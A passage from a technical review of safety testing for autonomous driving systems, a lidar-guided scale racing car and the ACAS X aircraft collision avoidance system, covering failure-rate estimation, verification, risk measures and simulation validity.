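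Norden and colleagues compared splitting with plain counting at equal numbers of runs. Splitting had up to ten times lower variance for the rarest failures, but plain counting was better when more than about one run in 1,000 met the threshold. They then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it as the distribution for importance sampling, which reduced the variance by a factor of about 100. They gave plain counting a budget that included the runs used for splitting, so this comparison is fairer than the one for the cross-entropy method.

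OpenPilot failed in roughly one in 10,000 ten-second runs. At 20 metres per second, each run covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure in 1,250 miles. This reference rate comes from about 160,000 plain runs. If 16 of them failed, as that rate implies, the exact 95% confidence interval is from one failure in about 770 miles to one in about 2,200.

The failures fell into four groups, by whether the camera faced direct sunlight or heavy rain and whether the cars had similar or different speeds. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera and OpenPilot's vision networks correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not allow for this uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the one in front. Testing the vision or the planning alone would have missed this fault. Norden and colleagues, who are not affiliated with Comma AI, recommend better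 vision in bad conditions and more cautious planning when the vision is uncertain. They report no change to the product.

The simulated system also differed somewhat from the one used on the road. CARLA had no radar model, and most cars with OpenPilot use radar to detect vehicles, so a real car might have avoided some of the crashes. The researchers left out driver monitoring and ran the software components in a fixed order so that they could repeat each run exactly.

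### Crash rates of whole driving systems

More recent studies test software that drives without human supervision. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a traffic simulator and uses it to test the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. About 6,000 test episodes took 936 hours on several cloud computers with 36 cores each. The tests produced 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the true positions of all objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so Autoware's perception networks were not tested.

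Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the same system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. They reported 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and found that the system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for.

Neither headline rate has a confidence interval, so the two are hard to compare. If each came from a plain count of 50 crashes, the standard errors would be about 0.6 and 0.4, and the difference of 1.15 crashes per 1,000 miles could easily be due to chance. Importance sampling would change these errors, so the comparison needs the actual intervals. Neither result is a failure rate with a confidence level for a neural network that drives the car. For such drivers on a highway, O'Kelly and colleagues still give the more complete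 result because they report standard errors, although their paper is eight years old.

Other recent work looks for dangerous scenarios rather than estimating a failure rate. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, takes scenarios from a Chinese database of real crashes and searches for variations that are dangerous for Baidu's Apollo driving system. The search found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios and 96.83% of those that end in a crash. These percentages measure how thorough the search was and do not depend on how often Apollo would encounter such scenarios.

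### Simulated and real traffic

Estimates from all these simulators are subject to the model error described in the first section, and in traffic the largest source of that error is other people's behaviour. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the failure probability is meaningful only to the extent that road conditions and human behaviour can be estimated. Parts of their traffic model come from data, but they chose the distribution of starting states by hand. Every car starts at between 10 and 20 metres per second, so a crash that requires another car to start at 30 has probability zero in their model.

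The learned part has better support. Kuefler and colleagues found earlier that simulated drivers trained this way resemble the recorded ones in their speeds, accelerations, lane changes and hard braking. But agreement on common behaviour is weak evidence about rare failures. If one run in 10,000 fails, the estimate depends on behaviour that may hardly occur in the recordings. The recordings also contain no self-driving cars, so they cannot show how people react to one. In addition, a single draw of the 404 weights sets the driving style of all five other cars, so if one is aggressive, they all are. Drivers on a real highway differ from one another, so a car is probably surrounded by five aggressive drivers less often than in the simulator.

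A conformance test could compare simulated with recorded traffic, one measurement at a time. Wang and colleagues applied their test to two published models of a Toyota engine system, one detailed and one simplified for easier analysis. The simplified model was supposed to represent the detailed one, but the observed distance between their distributions of the time taken to reach the desired fuel mixture was 1.00, the largest possible. Even a small distance would be weak evidence that two models produce rare events at similar rates. The distributions from two traffic models can differ by no more than 0.01 at every point while near-collisions occur in 0.01% of runs in one and 1% in the other.

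O'Kelly and colleagues and Norden and colleagues both reply that their search finds dangerous situations even if the traffic model is inaccurate. This is a good argument for using simulation to find faults. An engineer can replay the crash in direct sunlight, see that the planner ignored the uncertainty and fix it without knowing how often the sun is that low. But the argument does not justify the estimated rate or the order in which faults should be addressed. Norden and colleagues found that failures in rain were typically twice as likely as failures in sunlight, but this depends on the weather they put into the model.

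They regard real-world testing as the standard for measuring the rate itself and recommend it to confirm the evidence from simulation. That is possible for a system that fails often. At one failure per 1,250 miles, a fleet would have about eight failures in 10,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's crash rate is below the human rate in *TeraSim* of 1.86 crashes per million miles, the fleet would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash, and start again after every software change.

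Model error also matters less when the measured difference is large. Autoware's rate comes from simulated traffic and the human rate from real roads, so their ratio is accurate only if simulated and real traffic are equally dangerous. Simulated traffic would have to be about 2,000 times as dangerous as real traffic to explain the whole difference, which is hard to believe. If a system appeared to be twice as safe as a human, a twofold error in the traffic model would be enough to overturn that conclusion.

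A comparison within the simulator would be less sensitive to such errors. An engineer could replace the tested car with the human-driver model and run it in the same traffic. Crashes that other cars make unavoidable would then count against both the tested controller and the human-driver model.

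## A small racing car that steers by lidar

Norden and colleagues recommended tests on real roads to confirm the failure rates that simulators predict, but a full-size car may drive a thousand miles between failures. The F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, makes it easier to compare simulation with reality, because researchers can drive it along a corridor and let it hit the wall. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer this car, tried to prove that the networks would keep it away from the walls, and then counted crashes in a real hallway. The car comes from an autonomous racing competition, and its platform is now called RoboRacer, as in the survey *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025).

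### The car, its lidar and the hallway

The car's lidar sends out 1,081 laser rays over an angle of 270 degrees and measures how far each travels before it hits something, up to five metres. Ten times per second, the network receives some of these distances and returns a steering angle φ between −15 and 15 degrees. The car drives at constant motor power through a hallway that forms a square with four right turns. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the simulation, gives the hallway's width as 1.5 metres.

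Ivanov and colleagues describe the motion with a bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, v̇ = 1.633 (2.4 − v), θ̇ = (v / 0.45) tan φ

Here x and y are the car's position, v its speed and θ its heading. The speed approaches 2.4 metres per second, so the car moves up to 24 centimetres between two lidar readings. At full steering its turning radius is 1.68 metres, which is more than the width of the hallway. To get from the middle of one hallway to the middle of the next, the car has to start turning almost a metre before the inside corner. It then clears the corner by about 36 centimetres, and the required clearance is 30.

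In the lidar model, if the nearest point of a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves at an angle a from that direction, the reading is d / cos a. For a wall 0.75 metres away, the reading is 4.32 metres at 80 degrees and 4.79 metres at 81 degrees, so a one-degree change in heading can change a single input by almost half a metre.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, using two actor-critic algorithms: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and TD3, a variant that makes training more stable by using two evaluating networks instead of one. The car earned 10 points for every step without a crash, lost 100 for a crash, and lost a little for sharp steering on the straights. Twelve networks took 21 lidar rays as input, three for each combination of algorithm and size (two layers of 64 or of 128 neurons), and four more took 41 or 61 rays.

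### How far the proof reached

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig for the proof, a tool that computes bounds on all the states the car can reach. The car starts anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide and must stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to complete the first turn. The researchers had to divide the strip into 40 pieces of 5 millimetres, or 100 pieces of 2 millimetres, because the bounds became too loose on wider pieces.

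Verisig completed the proof for seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays. Each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average, for a total of 42 to 115 processor hours per network. With 41 rays, the smaller network took 3.3 hours per piece, and two of its 100 pieces were still unfinished after 24 hours. Verisig could not handle the larger network with 41 rays or either network with 61 rays.

The network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time, and the lidar model took most of the rest. When the car's position is known only within bounds, a ray that points near a corner could hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Sampling avoids this problem because in a simulated run the car has one exact position and each ray hits one wall.

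### Crashes in the real hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions but contained reflective surfaces. When a surface deflects a ray, the lidar registers no obstacle in that direction. Ivanov and colleagues therefore drove each of the twelve networks ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
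|---|---|---|
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, the seven proven networks completed 64 of 70 runs safely (91%) and the five unproven networks completed 45 of 50 (90%). The researchers conclude that the proof is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when there are few reflections, but these results do not show that it separates good networks from bad ones. In the unchanged hallway, one proven network completed none of its ten runs and another completed two, while two unproven networks completed eight each. The proofs may still be correct, since they assume a lidar that never loses a ray.

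Ten runs are also too few to rank most of the networks. One crash in ten runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the crash probability. The difference between the two algorithms in the unchanged hallway is far too large to be due to chance, although only six networks represent each algorithm.

To find out whether lost rays could explain the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the turn in the simulator:

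| Network | Safe in simulation with lost rays | Safe in the unchanged hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, first network | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, second network | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, first network | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, first network | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulated and physical results agree, as far as ten runs can show. This is rare evidence that a simulator models the right fault. Finding that fault required looking at the real lidar scans. Ivanov and colleagues knew about the fault but still could not train a network that coped with lost rays.

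### Two measures of how badly runs fail

Counting failures does not distinguish a run that breaks the requirement by one centimetre from one that ends in the wall. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, a later study of the same car, instead uses the robustness value, which here is the smallest distance to a wall during the run minus the distance the car has to keep. Reversing the sign gives a cost Z, which is positive if the car came too close.

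The value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest number that the cost does not exceed in at least a share β of runs. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share 1 − β:

VaR_β(Z) = min { a : P(Z ≤ a) ≥ β }

CVaR_β(Z) = minₐ ( a + E[max(Z − a, 0)] / (1 − β) )

Suppose that ten runs have robustness values of 30, 25, 22, 20, 15, 12, 10, 5, −5 and −25 centimetres, and that β is 0.8. The VaR is the eighth-smallest cost, −5, so the car had at least 5 centimetres to spare in eight of the ten runs. The CVaR is the average of the two largest costs, (5 + 25)/2 = 15. The formula gives the same result with a = −5. The two largest costs exceed a by 10 and 30, so the average excess over all ten runs is 4, and −5 + 4/0.2 = 15. If the worst run had broken the requirement by 7 centimetres instead of 25, the number of failures and the VaR would stay the same, but the CVaR would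 fall to 6.

These numbers describe only the ten runs. To make a claim about all possible runs, the study raises the level by a margin c that depends on the number of runs N. With confidence 1 − δ, the true VaR at level β is at most the sample's VaR at level β + c, where

c = √( ln(π²N² / (3δ)) / (2N) )

For N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, c is 0.016, so the limit for β = 0.9 is the cost that 91.6% of the sampled runs do not exceed. The N² in the formula comes from dividing δ among all possible sample sizes in inverse proportion to their squares, as in the repeated checks of the mountain car. An engineer can therefore recompute the limit after every run, but needs at least 889 runs to obtain one for β = 0.9. If the engineer fixes the number of runs beforehand, 29 runs are enough, and the largest cost among them is a valid limit.

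A negative limit at β = 0.9 means that the failure probability is at most 10%, and it also shows by how much the car clears the requirement. For the CVaR, the engineer must also know the largest possible cost, because a few unseen runs could otherwise raise the average by any amount. In the published formula for the CVaR limit, β stands for the share of runs in the tail, so entering 0.9 gives the average of the worst 90% instead of the worst 10%. The published values all lie above the corresponding VaR, which suggests that the researchers entered the right share.

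### Six networks and three lidar models

The researchers trained six new networks with 21 rays and simulated 50,000 right turns for each network with each of three lidar models, 900,000 runs in all. The first model, an ideal lidar also used in training, measures true distances with a little noise. The second loses five random rays for the whole run. The third is a generative adversarial network that learned to imitate readings from the real car by the same method as the simulated highway drivers, in which two networks train against each other.

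These are the limits in centimetres for β = 0.9, at 95% confidence:

| Network | VaR, ideal | VaR, lost rays | CVaR, lost rays | VaR, learned | CVaR, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DDPG, 64) | −9.1 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 (TD3, 64) | −5.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 3 (DDPG, 128) | −3.7 | 16.5 | 20.1 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| 4 (DDPG, 64) | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 5 (TD3, 128) | −6.7 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
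| 6 (TD3, 64) | −5.0 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

All six networks pass with the ideal lidar used in training, but none passes with either of the other lidar models, so an engineer who tested only with the ideal one would have accepted six unsafe networks. The engineer would also have chosen badly among them, because network 1 has the lowest VaR with the ideal lidar but the highest with the learned one. Network 6 moves from fifth place to first. The study states early on that the controller with the lowest risk in the nominal simulator will probably also do best on the real system, and that its experiments confirm this, but it later acknowledges that the car experiments do not. The claim fits the study's second example better, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The two safest of four networks in a simplified model of that vehicle were also the two safest in a detailed simulator.

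The lidar model with lost rays is crude, but its CVaR was a good guide to the CVaR with the learned lidar. The first ranks the networks 6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 3, and the second differs only in swapping 4 and 2. Choosing by VaR with lost rays would have favored network 4, which has the lowest VaR there but does badly in its worst runs, and this is the study's best argument for looking at the tail.

The learned lidar also differs from the real one. The researchers fed real and simulated readings to the networks and compared the resulting steering commands by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. The distance to the commands from real readings was between 0.9 and 2.4 with the learned lidar and between 2.0 and 7.6 with the ideal one. They compared commands only for the straight part before the turn because they did not know the real car's exact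 position. The researchers report no physical runs with the six networks.

### From one simulator to another

The study also derives a limit on the risk in a perturbed system from the risk in the nominal one. Start both systems in the same state with the same random numbers, and suppose that their states are never more than Δ apart. The smallest distance to a wall can then differ by at most Δ between the two runs. If the risk measure R never decreases when all costs rise, and rises by exactly Δ when every cost rises by Δ, it follows that

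R(perturbed) ≤ R(nominal) + Δ

VaR and CVaR both have these properties, but Δ is hard to find. One way to find it is to bound how much the car, the lidar and the network can each amplify a small difference. If together they multiply it by at most 1.1 per step and each step adds one centimetre, the bound after seven seconds, or 70 steps, is 79 metres. If the factor is 0.9, the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres, but the engineer has to show that the controller makes differences shrink.

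For the car, the researchers estimated the gap from data. They simulated 5,000 pairs of runs from the same starts, with lost rays in one run of each pair and the learned lidar in the other. The largest gap for each of the six networks was between 2.6 and 2.9. The theorem requires a limit that holds for every run, but at 95% confidence, up to 0.06% of runs could still exceed the largest gap observed.

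A second theorem treats the gap Γ as random and gives a tighter limit:

R(perturbed) ≤ R(nominal) + R(Γ)

The theorem requires that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. VaR does not always meet this condition, as CVaR does, but the study applies the theorem to both. Suppose 8% of runs go wrong with lost rays, and in a different 8% the learned lidar sends the car on a very different path. At β = 0.9, neither VaR is affected by its 8% of bad runs, so their sum shows no problem, even though 16% of runs with the learned lidar may fail. Adding the two VaRs at level 0.95 instead repairs the argument, because at most 5% + 5% = 10% of runs can then exceed the sum.

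Here is how the limits compare with the values from direct simulation, in metres:

| Measure | Direct, learned lidar | Limit with largest gap | Limit with random gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0.05–0.12 | 2.68–2.96 | 0.81–2.02 |
| CVaR | 0.10–0.18 | 2.72–3.04 | 1.63–2.53 |

The study calls its limits "a bit larger" than the direct values, but even the tighter ones are 11 to 21 times as large. They are too large to exclude anything. If the car has to keep 30 centimetres from the walls, as in the earlier study, and stops when it hits one, no run can break the requirement by more than 30 centimetres. The limits are loose because Γ compares the cars' states, while the requirement concerns only their distance from the walls, which can be the same for two cars a metre apart along the hallway.

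The order of the limits is more informative, since networks 5 and 6 rank best both under the random gap and in direct simulation. But the theory guarantees that a ranking will carry over only if two networks' risks differ by at least twice the largest gap, which is over five metres here, and the networks' VaRs with lost rays differ by at most 14 centimetres. The researchers point out that anyone who can estimate the gap already has runs of the perturbed system and could compute its risk directly. The 5,000 runs with the learned lidar would have been enough for that.

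### Checking the assumptions while the car drives

A program can watch for differences during the drive instead of bounding every possible difference in advance. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) list the assumptions behind a proof, such as the starting region and the size of the sensor noise, and build a monitor for each one. Each monitor uses recent readings to estimate the probability that its assumption holds. The program then combines the estimates, for instance by multiplying them. If two assumptions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.72. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

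Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on a mountain car and an underwater vehicle. For the mountain car, the product differed from the observed frequency of safe outcomes by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 24 and 29 for the single monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the product was about as accurate as the better single monitor. A low value could trigger a switch to a backup controller or a request for human help.

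Lin and colleagues built a monitor for the F1/10 hallway that predicts the danger directly. It forecasts the car's next five positions, computes the robustness value and subtracts a safety margin based on its recent errors. This is a version of the conformal method from the previous section that adapts as conditions change. After each forecast, the program updates its allowed error rate δₜ:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 (0.1 − eₜ)

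where eₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. A lower δₜ means a wider margin, so one error widens it as much as nine correct forecasts narrow it, and in the long run 10% of margins are too small. Over 200 steps, the maximum length of a run in the hallway, the guarantee allows up to 20.5%, and all these errors could fall just before a crash. With five rays missing, plain forecasts caught 48% of the violations and a fixed conformal margin 56%. The adaptive monitor, which also retrains its forecaster on its worst errors, did better than these alternatives in nearly all tests.

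### Left turns and higher speeds

The hallway has only right turns. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues studied other layouts using a coarse grid model of the car. Their network estimates the car's position from 21 rays, and a separate controller steers. They measured how often the network makes each possible mistake in each state, put these frequencies into a Markov chain and calculated the worst-case failure probability. With a good starting position, it was 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns. They suggest that a designer might accept the car on a clockwise track but should improve it before using it on an anticlockwise one. After six minutes of preparatory calculations, any sequence of turns was quick to check. The method treats the measured frequencies as exact, so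 the results have no confidence level.

More recent work on the car often adds a safety filter, a program that corrects a controller's dangerous commands. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) certifies a minimum share of the drivable area from which a learned filter and its backup controller can keep the car safe. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) replaces the lidar with a camera and tests the car in a model town.

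*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) questions whether lidar readings are a suitable input for racing. Its cars drive at up to 10 metres per second, four times as fast as in the hallway, and at that speed a scan cannot show soon enough what lies behind a sharp turn. The filter therefore uses an image of the track from above, which covers a larger area as the car speeds up. The researchers trained it on 20 tracks, tested it on three others and then ran it on a real car. They tracked the real car's position with an external motion-capture system because estimates from the onboard lidar drifted badly at higher speeds.

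## ACAS X collision avoidance tested on simulated aircraft encounters

Aircraft collision avoidance systems warn pilots of nearby aircraft and advise them how to avoid a collision. Analysts who test these systems have radar recordings of how aircraft come close to each other, so they have better evidence about the conditions they simulate than the racing car researchers, who had to guess how often a lidar loses rays. The newest family of systems, ACAS X, takes its advice from a large table of scores. The standard version contains no neural network, but researchers have proposed one to replace the table for unmanned aircraft, and they can test it with the same simulated encounters and measures.

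### From rules to a table of scores

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. It is used in the final minute before a possible collision. The system first issues a traffic alert and then, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

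Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. It assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction. If they would come too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and chooses the one that gives more vertical distance between them. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough distance, for instance 400 feet. These rules can work badly when an aircraft unexpectedly changes speed or direction. They are also hard to improve, because changing one can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict.

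For ACAS X, engineers instead describe the problem as a Markov decision process, like the one for Racetrack, and a program calculates the best advisory for every state. In the vertical version, a state consists of the height difference, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The other aircraft's accelerations and the pilot's delay are random. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one.

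The program starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and a climb advisory carries a penalty of 0.01 per step. Without an advisory, the height difference has a 60% chance of staying the same and a 20% chance of changing by 100 feet in each direction. With a climb advisory, the aircraft has an 80% chance of gaining 100 feet and otherwise stays at the same height. The two aircraft collide if the height difference is zero at the end. A descend advisory works the same way for an aircraft below the other.

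| Height above the other aircraft | One step left: no advisory | One step left: climb | Two steps left: no advisory | Two steps left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 feet | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 100 feet | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.012 |
| 200 feet | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

For an aircraft at 100 feet with two steps left, the cost of no advisory is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.048, where 0.01, 0.21 and 0 are the lowest costs one step later. Advising a climb has a lower cost. At 200 feet, waiting has the lower cost because the system can still advise a climb if the gap shrinks.

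In flight, measurement errors leave the exact state uncertain, so ACAS X averages the scores over the possible states and picks the action with the lowest average. Suppose one step is left and the aircraft is 200 feet above the other with probability 97% and 100 feet above with probability 3%. The average score is 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006 for no advisory and 0.01 for a climb, so the system issues no advisory. If the probability of 100 feet is 10% instead, the average score for no advisory is 0.02, and the system advises a climb.

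During the flight, the system adds further penalties that discourage descents near the ground and keep two equipped aircraft from moving in the same vertical direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb".

ACAS Xa is for airliners and selects from the same vertical advisories as TCAS. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, which may climb more slowly, so it also advises turns. The turn advisories come from a separate optimisation whose state has seven variables, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* gives the table sizes as 80 megabytes for Xa and 5 gigabytes for Xu. This difference explains the interest in compressing the Xu table into a neural network.

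### From radar tracks to test encounters

An encounter model is a probability model of how two aircraft come close to each other. Kochenderfer and colleagues published one for the United States in 2010. According to Katz and colleagues, this generation of models was built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States.

The analysts first search the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close and record features such as altitude, speed and turn rate. They then fit a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables in which each feature can depend on others:

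P(x₁, …, xₖ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | the features on which xᵢ depends)

These links keep the generated encounters realistic. Suppose 30% of encounters happen at low altitude, where 5% of aircraft are fast, compared with 80% higher up. Low, fast aircraft then make up 1.5% of the total, but a program that drew altitude and speed separately would make them 17%. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues described the American model as two such networks. One generates the aircraft's positions at their closest approach, and the other generates the changes in the pilots' commands over time.

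The European model in EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) follows the American design. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation, built it from over 12 million flight hours of radar data, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. Some of the recorded pilots were following TCAS advisories, and EUROCONTROL removed the effect of these advisories where it had a record of them. Otherwise, the simulated aircraft would have avoided each other before the tested system acted.

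In most random encounters, the aircraft would pass each other at a safe distance. EUROCONTROL therefore gave every encounter in its safety tests a horizontal miss distance below 500 feet. It argues that when two aircraft pass this closely, only chance keeps the distance from being zero. If miss distances are evenly spread up to half a nautical mile, about one encounter in six is below 500 feet, so this choice avoids about five-sixths of the runs. EUROCONTROL drew separate batches for four altitude bands and for encounters with one or two equipped aircraft, then combined the results with weights. This is a simple form of the weighting in the first section, in which all runs in a batch can share one weight.

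Each simulated second then has four steps:

1. The simulator calculates what the sensors measure, with or without random errors.
2. The collision avoidance system reads these values and may issue or change an advisory.
3. A pilot model determines when and how strongly the pilot responds.
4. The simulator moves both aircraft.

In the standard pilot model of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot responds to later advisories after 2.5 seconds. If a level aircraft receives its first advisory 25 seconds before the closest approach, this pilot moves it about 460 feet, compared with about 335 feet for a pilot who waits ten seconds.

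### Measuring safety and unnecessary alerts

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Analysts compare its probability with and without the system:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it)

Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system. With the system, 30 of these still end in an NMAC, and its advisories cause another 10 NMACs in encounters that would have been safe. The risk ratio is 40/4,000 = 0.01, with 0.0075 from the unresolved encounters and 0.0025 from the induced ones. The estimate depends mainly on these 40 events, so its relative standard error is about 16% despite the 100,000 encounters.

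The alert rate is the share of encounters in which the system issues an advisory, and the reversal rate is the share in which it changes a climb into a descent or a descent into a climb. If the system issues advisories in 12,000 of 100,000 encounters and reverses them in 600, the alert rate is 12% and the reversal rate is 0.6%. Some evaluations count aircraft instead of encounters. These rates also matter for safety because, according to EUROCONTROL, pilots who receive many false alerts may start to ignore them.

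Lee and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.0028 for a prototype of ACAS X and 0.008 for TCAS over 1.5 million encounters in which both aircraft had the same system. The alert rates were 0.42 and 0.51, respectively. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that TCAS divides the collision risk by 62 if both aircraft have it and their pilots respond. That is a ratio of 0.016, twice the TCAS figure from Lee and colleagues. If only one aircraft has TCAS, the factor is 8, or a ratio of 0.125. A risk ratio therefore means little unless the reader knows which encounters and pilot assumptions were used to calculate it.

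### ACAS Xa and TCAS in European traffic

EUROCONTROL tested ACAS Xa on encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. It simulated only the encounters, because most flight hours contain none. The radar data contributed 22,876 encounters to the safety model, or about one per 525 flight hours. At that rate, thirty billion hours would contain 57 million encounters. EUROCONTROL ran about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviours, which took three months on cloud computers. At 70 seconds each, these runs total 2.7 million simulated hours.

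| Measure | Result for ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit if pilots follow advisories | 16% to 24% greater |
| Safety benefit if one pilot does not | About 47% greater |
| Number of resolution advisories | About 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 85% instead of 97% |
| Two equipped aircraft between 5,000 and 13,500 feet | Slightly less effective |

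The range in the first row depends on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position. The missing advisories in the fourth row occurred only when the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from them.

The safety gain is much smaller than the one reported by Lee and colleagues, whose risk ratios imply 65% fewer NMACs. The mix of encounters may explain part of the difference, because EUROCONTROL included encounters in which only one aircraft has a collision avoidance system. If these were as common as encounters in which both aircraft have one, they would account for 89% of the remaining risk, based on the older TCAS estimates. Reducing the risk by 65% only in encounters where both aircraft have a system would then lower the total by 7%. The two studies also used different versions of ACAS X and different airspace.

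EUROCONTROL simulated each encounter with both systems, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose 900 encounters end in an NMAC with both systems, 100 only with TCAS and 60 only with Xa. If the totals of 1,000 and 960 came from separate encounters, their difference of 40 would be less than one standard error. A matched comparison excludes the 900 shared cases, and the same difference of 40 is then more than three standard errors.

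EUROCONTROL aimed for 95% confidence, but it used one-sided tests in the direction of whatever difference it observed. If two systems were equally good, EUROCONTROL would find one significantly better in about 10% of cases. It also continued its safety simulations until a result was significant or resources ran out, which can weaken the stated confidence, as with the mountain car. Many results had more than 99% confidence, so these problems matter most for the borderline ones.

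One reported weakness of Xa is based on only seven advisories, so it could be due to chance. In encounters where a single aircraft levels off 1,000 feet from another, Xa gave six advisories to aircraft that were climbing or descending slowly, and TCAS gave one. If each advisory came from a different encounter, chance would produce a split at least this uneven in favour of TCAS 6% of the time. A second weakness is based on more events and is unlikely to be due to chance. Xa failed to give a traffic alert at least five seconds before the advisory in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS.

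### Pilots who respond late or not at all

EUROCONTROL mostly assumed that pilots follow advisories in the standard way. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, cite an analysis of recorded advisories in which the overall probability of a response was only 0.56. If two pilots respond independently with this probability, both respond in 31% of encounters, one in 49% and neither in 19%. Treating a pilot who does not respond like an aircraft without TCAS, and using the older estimates, gives

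0.31 × 0.016 + 0.49 × 0.125 + 0.19 × 1 ≈ 0.26

This is 16 times the risk ratio for pilots who always respond. About three quarters of the ratio comes from encounters in which neither pilot responds, where better advisories make no difference. The real ratio could be much lower if pilots mostly ignore advisories when they can see there is no danger. In the analysis, responses depended strongly on whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach and whether the advisory reversed its vertical direction.

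To study such effects, the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the company everis built EUROCONTROL a simulator, CAVEAT, that can vary sensor errors and pilot behaviour within an encounter. EUROCONTROL also used CAVEAT for the comparison above, but with the standard pilot model. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), from the European air traffic research programme, also mentions a "typical" pilot model that reflects a wider range of observed responses.

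Stroeve used CAVEAT on four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in an NMAC if nobody had acted. The sets contained straight flight, horizontal turns, changes in vertical speed, and the two combined. He found that pilot performance affected the NMAC probability most, much more than the choice between TCAS and Xa. Flight paths usually had the second-largest effect and sensor errors the third. Because the encounters do not occur in the proportions found in real traffic, the results compare causes of failure but do not estimate how often NMACs occur. They also leave out NMACs that an advisory causes in an otherwise safe encounter.

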